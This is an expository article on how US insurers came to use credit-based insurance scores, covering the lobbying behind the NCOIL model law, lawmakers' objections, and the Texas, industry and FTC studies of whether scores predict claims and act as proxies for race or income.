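Louisiana legislators misread this total in a 2011 resolution, which described 48 states as having joined Washington State "in its stance against credit scoring". The Louisiana Department of Insurance's *Report on Insurers' Practice of Credit Scoring* (2012) corrected them, noting that most of those states, including Louisiana, had passed laws that expressly allowed scores.

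### The campaign

Insurers knew that the public disliked their use of credit scoring. In 2002 NAII ran focus groups in Chicago, Austin, Portland and Baltimore. Participants had not known that insurers used credit, and a clear majority were uncomfortable with or opposed to it. They did not believe that credit history had anything to do with risk. When the researchers explained the industry's evidence, they won at most "grudging acceptance". According to García, NAII considered this a victory, because bans resulted from consumer complaints.

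The campaign therefore focused on the agents who passed complaints on. Insurers held seminars for them, produced educational materials, and offered sessions that counted toward their continuing education, PropertyCasualty360 reported in 2003. Agents who could explain a price increase to an angry customer were less likely to ask a legislator for a ban. Legislators got a bill that was ready to file and already had the agents' support. Lynn Knauf of the Alliance of American Insurers, another trade group behind the bill, said that "so much of the debate was already done" before a state took it up.

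The main selling point was that most customers paid less because of scores. Whether they did depends on the comparison. García reprints an analysis of Farmers Insurance in Ohio by Birny Birnbaum, an economist at the Center for Economic Justice. When Farmers introduced credit scoring, it raised its base price by 100.5 percent and then gave discounts based on credit. The table shows the effect on customers who had been paying $100.

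| Credit discount | Share of the 84,329 policies | New price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | $200.50 |
| 25% | 13.7% | $150.38 |
| 40% | 26.7% | $120.30 |
| 60% | 21.5% | $80.20 |
| 71% | 29.3% | $58.15 |

More than nine in ten Farmers customers received a discount, but 49.2 percent paid more than before. If everyone had started at $100, the average price afterwards would have been about $105, so Farmers mostly moved the cost from some customers to others. This is one company in one state, and the analyst was a campaigner against scores, but the example does show that a count of discounts doesn't tell us how many customers pay less. Even the industry's figures on discounts were mixed. NAMIC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scoring* (2010), a briefing for policymakers, cites insurers' reports to Arkansas for 2008, in which credit lowered the price for 41.9 percent of customers, raised it for 13.9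 percent and made no difference to the others. It also cites a federal estimate that 59 percent of consumers pay less.

Research helped too. Two studies in 2003 linked scores to claims. The University of Texas released one in March at the request of the state's legislature, and EPIC Actuaries, a firm hired by insurers' trade associations, released the other in June. In Insurance Journal (2003), NAII's Robert Zeman credited both the studies and the NCOIL law with calming the debate. But nine states had enacted some form of the law before the EPIC study appeared, so it can't have persuaded them. It was more useful in later fights. In 2004 legislators introduced scoring bills in 26 states, and none passed a ban.

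The campaign changed public opinion much less. In a 2005 federal survey of more than 1,500 people, about two thirds did not know their credit history could affect their insurance. In a 2009 Iowa survey, 71 percent of respondents said insurers should not use credit history to set prices.

### What the lawmakers objected to

The sociologist Barbara Kiviat asked why legislators and regulators resisted credit scoring, given that the rating laws allowed prices based on expected costs. For *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), she read more than 6,600 pages of documents and listened to 28 hours of recordings. This material came from NAIC meetings, five congressional hearings, and hearings in Florida, Georgia, Michigan and Wisconsin. She also interviewed legislators who had worked on the NCOIL law.

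In 1995 regulators still doubted that scores predicted claims. Over the next few years, studies and visits to insurers convinced most of them, but regulators kept asking why the scores worked. This irritated insurers, who complained that nobody had ever asked them to explain their other rating factors. In 1996 regulators added a section on causes to a paper they had been drafting with the industry, and the American Insurance Association withdrew its support.

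Kiviat found that regulators mostly wanted a plausible story about whether people with low scores deserved to pay more, rather than scientific proof of causation. If careless people both miss payments and crash cars, a higher price seemed acceptable. At a 2009 hearing, Jay Bradford, the Arkansas insurance commissioner, offered a different story. He had voted for the NCOIL law as a state legislator who ran an insurance company. He said poorer people choose low deductibles and can't afford small repairs, so they have to claim for damage that richer people would pay for themselves. Both stories fit the same statistics, but many lawmakers thought it was unfair to charge people more for being poor.

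They also asked how people came to have low scores. Georgia's insurance commissioner objected in 2001 that some models penalized customers when a lender had failed to report the amount owed on an account. A Michigan legislator complained in 2002 that his grandparents, who paid cash for everything, would have to pay more. A score can't distinguish someone who stopped paying bills after being laid off from someone who didn't bother to pay them. Kiviat calls the lawmakers' response "de-commensuration", which means taking a single number apart to recover differences it hides. The exceptions for illness and job loss do this, and so does the rule on shopping around for a mortgage. The exceptions also cover divorce and military service, even though people choose them, which suggests that lawmakers were also protecting choices they approved of.

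This way of thinking had limits. A company can ignore a medical debt or count six inquiries as one, but it can't remove the effects of poverty or past discrimination from a credit report. NCOIL's members discussed how scores raised prices more for poor and minority customers, but decided not to address this in their law. Lawmakers who argued that some people with low scores deserved better didn't explain why people with high scores deserved to lose their discounts. When polls in 2006 suggested that Oregon voters would ban insurance credit scoring, the industry spent $5 million on messages defending it. In fights like this, the industry argued that people with good credit shouldn't have to subsidize people with bad credit.

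According to a summary of the study on The Society Pages, a sociology website, policymakers did not object to predictions for being mysterious or confusing. The record mostly supports this. People can object that a model is secret, complex or unexplained. Lawmakers gave way on secrecy, and most states accepted a law that hid the formulas from the public. But they cared a great deal about the missing explanation, because without it they couldn't tell who was to blame for a low score.

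The misfortune clause is the best evidence for Kiviat's account, because the text that insurers and agents negotiated lacked one and several states added it. Another good example is Alaska's 2003 law, which bars insurers from counting credit history affected by a joint account with a former spouse.

Other parts of the law fit Kiviat's account less well. Ideas about what customers deserve don't explain why insurers must pay agents' legal costs. The rules on inquiries and medical debts look like moral judgments, but if the Center for Economic Justice is right, score developers had already adopted them. Even the tolerance for secrecy was partly a result of lobbying. Nebraska's bill did not protect the models as trade secrets until NAII got it amended. Kiviat acknowledges that her documents almost exclusively record what people said in public, which makes them better evidence of arguments than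 of bargains. Her account explains well which exceptions lawmakers wanted, but the agents' change of sides and the industry's ready-made bill are also needed to explain why lawmakers settled for exceptions.

### Whom the law protected

Consumer groups thought the law's real purpose was to protect credit scoring. García urged states to repeal it and proposed a complete ban for car and home insurance, adapted from Maryland's statute. The Center for Economic Justice called the law "pretend" consumer protection that left insurers' practices virtually unchanged. Insurers disagreed, and NAII's Dan Snider said many companies had to change how they did things. But another NAII lawyer, Laura Kotelman, shared the critics' view that the law left credit scoring largely intact. She praised the model law for helping legislators find a compromise that "does not significantly diminish the value of this highly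 predictive tool".

It is less clear that the law prevented bans that would otherwise have passed. In 2002, when there was no model law and the agents were still angry, the only ban that passed was Maryland's ban on scores in home insurance. The law gave legislators whose voters were complaining something other than a ban to vote for. JoAnn Osmond, who sponsored the Illinois version, called it "a first step". She expected credit scoring to spread further and wanted to make sure that insurers used it properly. NCOIL's legislative director, Candace Frick, predicted that states that had adopted the law would not go on to ban scores. NCOIL has not amended the model law since 2009 and readopted it on November 15, 2025.

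## The studies that tested whether scores predict claims, 2000 to 2005

In 1996 the NAIC noted that no independent party had tested credit history against several rating factors at once. Between 2000 and 2005 an insurer's actuary, a university, the Texas insurance regulator and a firm hired by insurers' trade associations each published a test. All four found that people with poor credit cost more to insure, but the tests varied widely in how well they ruled out other explanations.

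### Why a simple comparison proves little

An insurer already knows a driver's age, address and driving record, so the useful question is whether it learns anything more from the score. Suppose that young drivers cost $200 a year in claims and older drivers cost $100, whatever their scores. Young people have short credit histories, so most score poorly.

| | Young drivers | Older drivers | Average cost |
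|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 drivers with poor scores | 800 at $200 | 200 at $100 | $180 |
| 1,000 drivers with good scores | 200 at $200 | 800 at $100 | $120 |

The drivers with poor scores cost 50 percent more on average, but the gap disappears within each age group, so the score adds nothing once the insurer knows a driver's age. An insurer that already charges young drivers double and also charges more for poor scores would be charging most young drivers a second time for being young.

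Suppose that within each age group, drivers with poor scores cost 10 percent more than in the table and drivers with good scores cost 10 percent less. The averages become $198 and $108, a gap of 83 percent, but the gap within either age group is only 22 percent. The score now adds information beyond age, but an insurer that set its prices from the simple comparison would badly overcharge people with poor scores.

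So a study that did not control for the other factors could not show how much value, if any, the score had of its own. This also mattered legally, because if the gap vanished with those controls, the score would be a stand-in for something else, possibly something illegal to use, such as race.

### Three studies built on insurers' records

The first of the four studies was *The Impact of Personal Credit History on Loss Performance in Personal Lines* (2000), by Monaghan, an actuary at MetLife. Monaghan used an insurer's records of car policies written in 1993, before the company considered credit. A credit vendor found archived credit files for about 170,000 of the 270,000 policies. Monaghan then compared loss ratios through the end of 1995, two to three years after the policies began.

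He looked at individual items in the credit report instead of a score. Drivers with three or more collection records had a loss ratio 56 percent above average, and those with three or more bankruptcies, liens or court judgments had one 50 percent above average. On home policies, the equivalent groups had loss ratios more than 90 percent above average. The amount of an overdue debt hardly mattered. The loss ratio was about 70 percent for people with no overdue debt and in the nineties for people with almost any overdue amount above a few dollars.

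Monaghan combined the worst items into one broad group, whose loss ratio was 33 percent above average for cars and 74 percent above average for homes. He then checked this group against other characteristics, mostly one at a time. Drivers under 25 in the worst credit group had a loss ratio of 121 percent, against 53 percent for those in the best group. Among drivers aged 60 and over, the figures were 110 and 67 percent. Age alone therefore did not explain the difference.

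His most striking comparison was between drivers with a clean record and poor credit, whose loss ratio was 93 percent, and drivers with good credit and more than two accidents or violations, whose loss ratio was 66 percent. The company had already charged the second group extra for their records, so their claims were divided by larger premiums, and their lower ratio doesn't show that they drove better. *The Use of Credit History for Personal Lines of Insurance* (2002), the American Academy of Actuaries' review for the NAIC, makes this point. The reviewers also noted that the study covered only new customers at one insurer, and that comparing two characteristics at a time can't show what happens when age, territory and driving record all overlap with credit.

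The 100,000 missing credit files are another weakness. Monaghan attributed them partly to outdated addresses for customers who had left. He also found that customers with poor credit left more often. Of those with two or more collection records, 30 percent still had their policies at the end of the period, against 49 percent of those with none. The missing files probably included many people with poor credit, and nobody knows what their claims were like.

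The University of Texas study came next, in March 2003. Bill Ratliff, then the state's lieutenant governor, had requested it. For *A Statistical Analysis of the Relationship Between Credit History and Insurance Losses*, Kellison, Brockett and colleagues (2003) asked the companies that made up the top 70 percent of the Texas car insurance market for random samples of policies from early 1998. Five insurers supplied 175,647 policies. ChoicePoint calculated a score for about 87 percent of the policyholders.

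The researchers ranked the policies by score and divided them into ten equal groups. The loss ratio was 53 percent higher than expected in the worst tenth and 25 percent lower than expected in the best. Claims averaged $918 a policy in the worst tenth and $558 in the best.

Kellison and colleagues relied on the loss ratio to control for other factors. Most of the insurers did not yet use credit scores in 1998, so their premiums did not reflect them, but the method still depended on the insurers having priced everything else correctly. Consumer and civil rights groups, including the Center for Economic Justice, told the FTC in 2004 that a proper study must not use loss ratios and should look directly at the number and cost of claims. Kellison and colleagues also reported that people with poor scores had larger claims, but they measured size relative to the premium, so a $1,000 claim counted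 for more on a cheap policy than on an expensive one.

The study's most impressive number was a correlation of 0.95 between scores and loss ratios, but it was calculated from ten group averages, and averaging removes most of the luck in who has an accident. Only 12 percent of the policies in the worst tenth had a loss ratio above the expected level that year, against 9 percent in the best tenth. The Texas Department of Insurance later explained how scores can predict group losses much better than individual ones by describing a coin that lands on heads 55 percent of the time. Knowing about the bias hardly helps anyone guess the next flip, but it helps a lot in predicting the total over 1,000 flips. Insurers care about total losses, but a customer with a poor score and no claims sees only their own result.

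Insurers' groups welcomed the study and read more into it than it contained. In Claims Journal's *Industry Groups Say Texas Report Supports Credit Score Claims* (2003), Joe Woods of the Alliance of American Insurers said research showed that people who manage their finances responsibly tend to look after their homes and cars responsibly too. Kellison and colleagues had written that they did not investigate causes. Two of them, Brockett and Kellison, later addressed the causes in *Empirical Evidence on the Use of Credit Scoring for Predicting Insurance Losses* (Golden, Brockett and colleagues, 2016), which proposed psychological, social and biochemical explanations.

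The third study, *The Relationship of Credit-Based Insurance Scores to Private Passenger Automobile Insurance Loss* (Miller and Smith, 2003), was much larger and controlled for many factors at once. Miller and Smith worked at the firm EPIC Actuaries, and four trade associations paid for the study: the Alliance, the American Insurance Association, NAII and NAMIC. They used a random sample from all fifty states, equivalent to insuring nearly 2.7 million cars for a year, and also a ChoicePoint score. They fitted generalized linear models to the number of claims and to their average cost, separately for six kinds of car cover.

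Their main example was property damage liability. Before they controlled for other factors, the worst tenth of scores cost 48 percent more than a middle group and the best tenth cost 24 percent less. With those factors in the model, the figures were 33 percent more and 19 percent less. The other factors accounted for about a third of the gap between the worst and best tenths, which fell from 95 percent to 64 percent. Nearly all of the remaining gap came from how often people claimed, because the average cost of a property damage claim was almost the same at every score level.

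The same data show that loss ratios can be misleading. Measured by loss ratio, the worst tenth was only 12 percent above the middle group instead of 48 percent. Miller and Smith attributed the difference to premiums, which vary with each insurer's rating plan. By 2001 most large insurers used credit data, so part of the difference probably arose because premiums already reflected credit.

Miller told Claims Journal (2003) that the results were "more compelling than we anticipated". Consumer groups were less impressed, because outsiders could not check whether the insurers had supplied complete and accurate records. Miller and Smith stated that they had sole responsibility for the work, and they did not share the database with the sponsors, but outsiders still could not verify the insurers' records.

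The study also had a technical weakness in how it defined territories. Insurers in different states use different ones, so Miller and Smith made their own by sorting postal codes into twenty groups by population density. A crowded rich district and a crowded poor one could land in the same group. If the two districts differed in both claims costs and credit scores, an effect of place could look like an effect of the score.

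Lobbying material that cited the study did not always respect its limits. Miller and Smith warned that their results applied only to car insurance. A 2004 briefing by NAMIC, one of the study's sponsors, discussed car and home claims together and gave the 33 and 19 percent figures as averages. It also called credit experience an accurate predictor of the size of a loss, although Miller and Smith had found that loss size changed little with credit score for the cover those figures describe.

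### The study Texas ordered

Texans had been complaining about insurers' use of credit for a decade. J. Robert Hunter, a former Texas insurance commissioner, recalled a woman who lost her policy because she had almost filed for bankruptcy (Tuckey, 2005, *Insurers stand by rating criteria*). Credit-related complaints to the state insurance department rose from 40 in 2000 to more than 600 in 2002.

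Texas's 2003 law on credit scoring ordered the state's insurance department to study whether scores predicted claims and whether their use disadvantaged any group, including by race and income. The department collected data on about 2 million policies from six large insurer groups, generally for policies issued in 2001. It tested the companies' own models, six for car insurance and three for home insurance, so the results did not depend on a single vendor's score. Researchers from the University of Texas and Texas A&M University reviewed the work. The department did not show the insurers the details before publication, but it also did not formally audit their data.

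Earlier researchers had inferred policyholders' race from the racial makeup of their neighborhoods. The Texas department matched policyholders individually to the state's driver's license records, which gave their race, and used a list of surnames to identify Hispanic policyholders. It acknowledged that the list would misclassify some people. It had only the median income for each postal code.

The first report, the Texas Department of Insurance's *Use of Credit Information by Insurers in Texas*, came out at the end of December 2004. Average scores were roughly 10 to 35 percent worse for Black policyholders than for white policyholders, depending on the insurer, and 5 to 25 percent worse for Hispanic policyholders. At one car insurer, Black drivers made up about 33 percent of the lowest band of scores and 2 percent of the highest. Differences by income were smaller, and slight in about half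 of the data sets, but income was measured by the median for a postal code, which is crude.

The December report also compared scores with claims, without controlling for anything else, and found a strong relationship. The department cautioned that factors other than scores could explain some of the claims. Young drivers may have more claims because they have less driving experience, and claims may be high in some areas because of traffic and crime.

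Both sides found support for their views in the report. The Insurance Council of Texas said it confirmed that scores were accurate and "colorblind". Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice called credit scoring "21st century redlining", after the old practice of refusing loans or insurance to minority neighborhoods. The Property Casualty Insurers Association of America asked lawmakers to wait for the full analysis, Claims Journal reported.

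That analysis followed on January 31, 2005. It covered almost 2 million vehicle-years (one vehicle-year is one car insured for one year) and more than 600,000 house-years. For cars, the model included territory, driving record, amount of cover, discounts, the driver's age, and a class based on the driver's age, sex, marital status and use of the car. For homes, it included territory, fire protection, construction type, insured value and deductible. The department analyzed each insurer separately and checked its statistical models against a simpler actuarial method.

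The score predicted the number of claims for every insurer and every type of cover. People in the worst tenth of scores typically had 1.5 to 2 times the claims costs of people in the best tenth. For car liability, the department found little or no evidence that the score predicted how large a claim would be. For homes, it found some evidence, but mold and storm claims in the data made it hard to be sure.

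The department also ranked the factors by how much each added to the predictions. For car insurance, the class of driver and vehicle use came first at every insurer. Credit score, driving record and territory came next, in an order that varied among insurers.

Miller and Smith had found that controls removed about a third of the gap, while the Texas department reported that controls left it unchanged. It is unclear why the two findings differ, but most of the gap remained in both. The department had also repeated its car analysis with smaller territories, built from groups of postal codes, and reached the same conclusions about scores. That makes it less likely that coarse territories explain the result in the trade associations' study.

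This was the strongest evidence so far. It came from a regulator and used the number and cost of claims instead of loss ratios, as the consumer groups had asked. But the model did not include race and income, which the groups had also asked for.

### Why the commissioner changed his mind

José Montemayor, the Texas insurance commissioner, had expected a different result. In the letter accompanying the January report, he wrote that he had suspected the score's value was "superficial" and came from other risk factors. If so, he reasoned, the score would be a surrogate for an unlawful factor. He could then have connected its uneven effect on different races to intentional discrimination, and either banned it or set the permitted price difference at zero.

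The study did not support Montemayor's suspicion. He concluded that scores added real information, that they were not based on race, and that they were not "a precise indicator of one's race", since many minority policyholders had good scores. He therefore had no legal basis for a ban, even though scores affected some groups more heavily than others. He argued that this is true of every rating factor to some extent, and that banning them all would mean charging everyone the same price.

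His legal conclusion was sound on the findings he had, but those findings don't fully answer his original question. The January model showed that the score was not just a stand-in for age, territory or driving record, which are lawful factors. The model left out race, even though the department had that data for most car policyholders. A score can draw some of its predictive power from race without indicating race precisely. Testing for that requires adding race to the model and seeing how much of the score's effect remains, as the FTC did in its 2007 study.

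Montemayor was also less enthusiastic about scores than the industry's praise suggested. He wrote that measuring risk strictly by the numbers "can seem callous", and that if scores only divided Texans, their continued use "may simply not be worth it". He opposed a sudden ban or a tight cap on price differences because either would raise premiums for many people at once. He advised legislators to phase out the practice if they wanted to end it.

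Senator Rodney Ellis of Houston called credit scoring "morally unacceptable" the day after the report came out, according to Hays (2005), in *Texas Legislator Calls Credit Scoring Immoral*. Smith (2005), in *Naked City*, counted three bills to ban it and quoted Ellis asking, "Do tornadoes avoid people with good credit scores?" Ellis was right that credit has little to do with storms, but the score predicted other claims better. When the department counted all home claims in the January report, the score ranked fourth among the factors that predicted how many claims people made. When it left out water and weather damage, the score ranked first on average.

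Insurance Journal's *Texas House Committee Hears Testimony on Insurance Score Ban* (2005) reported that insurers at a hearing on one of the bills said the protections the legislature had passed in 2003 made a ban unnecessary. Texas did not ban scores. The legislature moved its rules on them into a new chapter of the insurance code, which still governs their use and requires the department to keep the study on its website. By June 2005, Tuckey was asking whether credit scoring had become a "fait accompli" nationally.

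### What the studies could not settle

None of the four studies established why scores predicted claims. Monaghan listed several possible reasons and called them "speculation". Miller and Smith wrote that they had not tried to explain the relationship, and the Texas department said the same.

The studies also counted claims, not accidents. Monaghan described two drivers who each suffer damage that costs $100 more than their deductible. The one with money may decide that $100 isn't worth the trouble or the risk of a higher premium, while the one short of cash files a claim. The insurer would then record one claim for two identical accidents. This can't fully explain the link between scores and car claims, because the Texas data covered only liability insurance, which pays for harm to other people, and those claims usually start with the person whose car was hit. But a driver with savings can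 still pay for a dented bumper privately, and insurers' records would never show it.

Insurers pay for claims, so it hardly matters to them whether a driver has more accidents or only reports more of them. But it matters a great deal to whether the price seems fair, because a driver who has more accidents puts everyone else on the road at risk, whereas a driver who has the same number but reports more of them is only using the insurance they paid for.

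Evidence that scores predicted claims also did not establish how much more people with poor scores should pay. In the December report, the department found that the price difference due to the score alone was 11 percent in one case and 400 percent in another. In January it found that the tenth of customers with the worst scores cost 1.5 to 2 times as much as the tenth with the best. The comparison isn't exact, because the figure for each tenth is an average and few people are at the extremes, as the department noted. Still, companies that charged such different amounts could all cite the same research. Miller and Smith warned that their own risk figures were highly unlikely to suit any particular company as price factors.

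All of these studies examined only people who had bought insurance, so their data left out anyone an insurer had turned away because of a credit report or quoted a price they couldn't afford. Consumer groups told the FTC that companies seldom kept records of those applicants for long. The Texas department's review of filings suggests the number of people left out was not trivial. Insurers with 55 percent of the state's car premiums used credit to set prices or price tiers, and the share was 82 percent when insurers that used it to accept or reject applicants were included.

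## The federal study of 2007 on race, income and the missing explanation

The Texas study left open how much of the score's predictive power came from acting as a proxy for race. Congress had already ordered a federal study of that question in a December 2003 law amending the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The law required the FTC to test whether scores predicted claims after controlling for race and other protected characteristics. The FTC also had to determine whether scores made insurance harder to get or afford for particular groups, and whether factors that hurt those groups less could predict claims about as well.

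The report was due in December 2005. The FTC published it in July 2007, after its commissioners approved it by four votes to one. It covered only car insurance.

### What neighborhood averages could show

Missouri had studied race earlier, with cruder data. In January 2004 its insurance department published Brent Kabler's *Insurance-Based Credit Scores* (2004), which compared the average scores of twelve large insurers' customers in each postal code with the race and income of its residents. Scores fell as the share of minority or lower-income residents rose, even after Kabler controlled for education, marital status and housing values. The average score was 12.8 points lower in the lowest-income areas than in the wealthiest, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Missouri Study Slams Credit Scoring, Ban Is Asked* (2004). Governor Bob Holden called for a ban on insurance credit scoring, as Insurance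 Journal's *Mo. DOI Finds Insurance Scoring Harms Poor, Minorities; Governor Calls for Ban* (2004) reported.

An industry critique in Claims Journal (2004) correctly pointed out that the study did not look at claims and had no data on individual policyholders' ethnicity. The lack of claims data was the bigger gap, because the rating laws allow price differences that match expected claims. The missing ethnicity data mattered less. Low scores in a mostly Black neighborhood could in theory belong to its white residents, but the FTC later judged it very unlikely that neighborhoods would differ this way if individuals did not. Kabler answered the technical criticism in a journal article, *A Reply to Criticism of the Missouri Department of Insurance Study* (2004).

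### How the FTC built its database

The FTC started with the records that insurers had supplied for the trade associations' 2003 study. Five of those insurers, which together had 27 percent of the American car insurance market in 2000, agreed to share their records. These covered 1.4 million policies in force at any time between July 1, 2000, and June 30, 2001, or about 1.8 million vehicle-years. ChoicePoint calculated a score for each policy's first named customer from credit files archived in June 2000, so accidents during the study year could not have affected the scores.

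Insurers don't record their customers' race. The FTC got this information from the Social Security Administration, which asks about race when people apply for a Social Security card. To save money, it requested the data only for a sample of 400,000 policies, which included every policy with a claim and a random selection of the rest. After incomplete matches and other exclusions, most of the published results came from 275,509 policies.

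Before 1981 the application form offered only "white", "Black" or "other" as answers. More than half of the people with usable answers had filled in only the old form. For those who had answered "white" or "other", the FTC used surname, sex, birthplace and census block to estimate the probability that they were Hispanic or Asian. One person might count as 85 percent white, 10 percent Asian and 5 percent Hispanic. For income, the FTC had only the median for each person's census tract, a small neighborhood.

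The sample also had too few minority customers. Black car owners made up 4.3 percent of the sample but 8.4 percent of car owners nationally, and Hispanic car owners made up 2.8 percent of the sample but 7.8 percent nationally. The FTC gave the underrepresented groups more weight to match the national figures.

As a check, the FTC used a separate database of claims that ChoicePoint collected from most major car insurers. The database covered 1995 to 2003, so the FTC could compare scores with claims from after the study year as well as during it.

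### How well scores predicted claims

The table gives the ratio of claims costs for the lowest-scoring tenth of customers to those for the highest-scoring tenth. Bodily injury liability pays for people the driver injures, collision cover for crash damage to the driver's own car, and comprehensive cover for theft, vandalism, fire and hail.

| Cover | No controls | Controlling for ordinary rating factors | Also controlling for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income |
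|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage liability | 1.9 | 1.70 | 1.73 |
| Bodily injury liability | 2.4 | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision | 2.6 | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Comprehensive | 2.5 | 1.95 | 1.74 |

As in the earlier studies, most of the difference came from how often people claimed. The average claim was about the same size at every score level, except under comprehensive cover, where it was $1,032 in the lowest tenth and $688 in the highest. The FTC thought this might be because people with low scores were more likely to have their cars stolen, and thefts lead to large claims.

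These differences between groups do little to predict whether any one driver will make a claim. Drivers with scores in the lowest tenth made about 12 collision claims a year per hundred cars, and those in the highest tenth made about 5. At least 88 of every hundred cars in the lowest-scoring tenth therefore had no collision claim that year.

The separate claims database showed a similar link between scores and claims for the study year. In the following six months, the link was about as strong for comprehensive cover, somewhat weaker for property damage and much weaker for collision. The FTC suggested that scores may lose predictive power as they age. But it did not control for other factors in this comparison, and it could find claims only for people who had not moved. If people with low scores moved more often, more of their later claims would have been missing, making the link look weaker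 than it was. But if scores do lose much of their predictive power within 18 months, the 36 months that NCOIL's model law generally allows between updates is too long.

The FTC also estimated how much using scores would shift costs between customers. Predicted claims fell for 59 percent of customers, by a median of 13 percent, and rose for the other 41 percent, by a median of 16 percent. Insurers later cited the 59 percent as the share of consumers who pay less. The FTC had measured predicted claims, not prices, because insurers had set many of the premiums in its data without scores. It said its method probably overstated the effect scores had had by then.

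The FTC learned much less about whether scores made insurance easier or harder to get. Insurers told it that scores let them accept riskier customers and cut their costs, but they supplied little hard data. States run programs for drivers whom no private insurer will cover. The share of cars in these programs changed in almost the same way in states that allowed scores as in states that did not. Claims involving uninsured drivers rose relative to injury claims in states that allowed scores, but mostly between 1997 and 2000, before scores affected most people's prices. The FTC had no records of applicants whom insurers had turned away.

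### What the proxy test measured

Black and Hispanic policyholders had much lower scores on average. Twenty-six percent of Black policyholders were in the lowest tenth of scores and 3 percent in the highest, compared with 19 and 5 percent of Hispanic policyholders. White and Asian policyholders were spread fairly evenly across the tenths. The median Black policyholder was at the 23rd percentile of all scores. Controlling for age, sex and neighborhood income raised that only to the 27th, and the FTC did not know what explained the rest of the gap.

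A gap like this raises the group's prices whether or not the score is a proxy for race. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 drivers. In both groups, drivers with low scores cost the insurer $150 a year and drivers with high scores cost $100. Group A has 700 drivers with low scores and group B has 300. An insurer that ignores scores charges everyone the average, $125. If it uses scores, the average price becomes $135 in group A and $115 in group B. Group A now pays 17 percent more than group B, which is a large disparate impact, but the proxy effect is zero because knowing a driver's group as well as their score would not improve the insurer's predictions.

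Now suppose that drivers in group A also cost $20 more at every score level, perhaps because more cars get stolen where they live. Group A makes up most of the drivers with low scores, so low scorers now average $164 and high scorers average $106. Of that $58 gap, only $50 comes from the score. The other $8 is the proxy effect, the part of group A's extra cost that the score picks up.

With prices of $164 and $106, group A pays $146.60 on average, which is 8.6 percent above the overall average of $135. An insurer that charged only for the real $50 gap could collect the same total with prices of $160 and $110. Group A would then pay $145, or 7.4 percent above the average. The proxy effect therefore accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the 8.6 percent difference.

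The FTC did a similar calculation with real claims. It first predicted each customer's claims from the ordinary rating factors, then added the score and recorded how the average prediction changed for each group. It then fitted the model again with race, ethnicity and neighborhood income as controls, which removed the part of the score's effect that came from those characteristics. Finally, it used this corrected effect to predict everyone's claims again, without using anyone's race.

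| Group | Change in predicted claims from using scores | Change using the corrected score effect | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +10.0% | +8.9% | 1.1 |
| Hispanic | +4.2% | +3.5% | 0.7 |
| Asian | −4.9% | −4.8% | −0.1 |
| White | −1.6% | −1.4% | −0.2 |

The proxy effect therefore accounted for about a ninth of the increase for Black policyholders and a sixth for Hispanic policyholders. The rest arose because these groups had lower scores and because, among people of the same race, lower scores went with higher claims.

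The size of the proxy effect varied by type of cover. A score can act as a proxy for race only if claims differ by race after controlling for the other factors. For property damage, Black and white policyholders' claims cost almost the same, and the FTC found no proxy effect. For the other three covers, Black policyholders' claims cost 43 to 63 percent more. The proxy effect was largest for comprehensive cover, but the FTC advised caution about that result. Its measure of local risk used crash claims, which predict theft poorly, so race may partly have been a proxy for living in areas with more car theft.

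For property damage cover, Black policyholders' lower scores would raise their prices, even though their claims as a group cost about the same as those of similar white policyholders. At the same score, Black policyholders' claims cost an estimated 7 percent less than white policyholders' claims. That difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but if it is real, pricing by score overcharges Black policyholders for this cover.

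Other rating factors had proxy effects too. Territory raised Black policyholders' predicted claims by 5.4 percent, or 4.7 percent with the controls. Past claims raised them by 2.4 percent, or 2.2 percent with the controls. A rule against any factor with some proxy effect would also ban territory and claims history. But the score raised Black policyholders' predicted claims much more than any other factor the FTC tested.

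The proxy effect may be somewhat larger than the FTC estimated. When the FTC inferred race from census data alone, the estimated effect shrank, as one would expect from a less precise measure. The main analysis also relied partly on estimates of ethnicity, so it may have understated the effect for Hispanic policyholders. The figure for Black policyholders is probably more reliable, because nearly everyone who answered "Black" on the old form gave the same answer on the new one.

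The FTC also found that scores predicted claims within every racial and ethnic group it checked, so they were not solely a proxy for race or ethnicity. But a score can predict claims within every group and still get some of its predictive power from race, as the second invented example shows. The American Insurance Association therefore went too far when, in a letter to the NAIC, it treated prediction within groups as the test of whether scores were a proxy at all.

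The test also takes people's credit histories as given. The National Consumer Law Center, which wants to ban insurance scores, argues that racial gaps in credit scoring come from past discrimination that kept minorities from building wealth. If that is right, an unpaid debt may result from discrimination and still predict claims equally well for everyone, and the FTC's method would not count this as a proxy effect. Jon Leibowitz voted to release the report, but in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz* (2007) he called the results "no cause for celebration" and the racial gaps a "disturbing reminder" of past discrimination.

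### Whether scores stand in for income

The FTC's neighborhood figures were a weak measure of income, since rich and poor people can live in the same area. In *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?*, Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum (2016) studied households that had bought both car and home policies from one American insurer. They measured income by the median for each household's census tract and by the insured value of its home, which is closer to a personal measure. With either measure, they found that the score did not act as a proxy for income in a standard model of car claims.

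This is good evidence against the idea that scores simply measure poverty, but it has limits. All of the customers came from one company and had home policies, so the sample likely left out many poorer people who can't afford a home. The value of a house is also a poor guide to whether its owner has just lost a job or run up medical debts, so the study is weaker evidence on whether scores pick up sudden money trouble.

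### The search for a score with smaller gaps

Congress also wanted to know whether insurers could predict claims just as well with less effect on minorities. The FTC began with the fifteen-variable score it had built without regard to race. It then tried three other ways of choosing and weighting the credit variables.

One version of the score was built while controlling for race, ethnicity and neighborhood income, so that variables could not gain predictive power by standing in for them. It kept thirteen of the original fifteen variables. Another was built using data on white customers only, so race could not help predict claims. Eight variables changed, but they still covered the same subjects, such as late payments, debt levels and applications for credit. Both versions predicted claims about as well as the original, and both left the gaps between Black, Hispanic and white customers almost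 unchanged. This fits the proxy result, since removing race's contribution should change little if little of the score's power comes from race.

The last approach penalized variables that differed by race. At each step, the FTC rated how well a variable predicted claims, rated how well it predicted whether someone belonged to a minority group, and subtracted twice the second rating from the first. The resulting score had no variables directly about late payments. It put 14 percent of Black customers in the lowest tenth, compared with 27 percent under the original score, but predicted claims far less well. Subtracting the second rating only once left much larger racial gaps.

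The FTC concluded that there was "no readily available scoring model" that did both jobs, and acknowledged that someone else might still build one. That fairly summarizes what the FTC tried, but it searched only among 180 variables from credit reports. It did not test whether better information from outside those reports, such as how far people drive, could replace part of the score.

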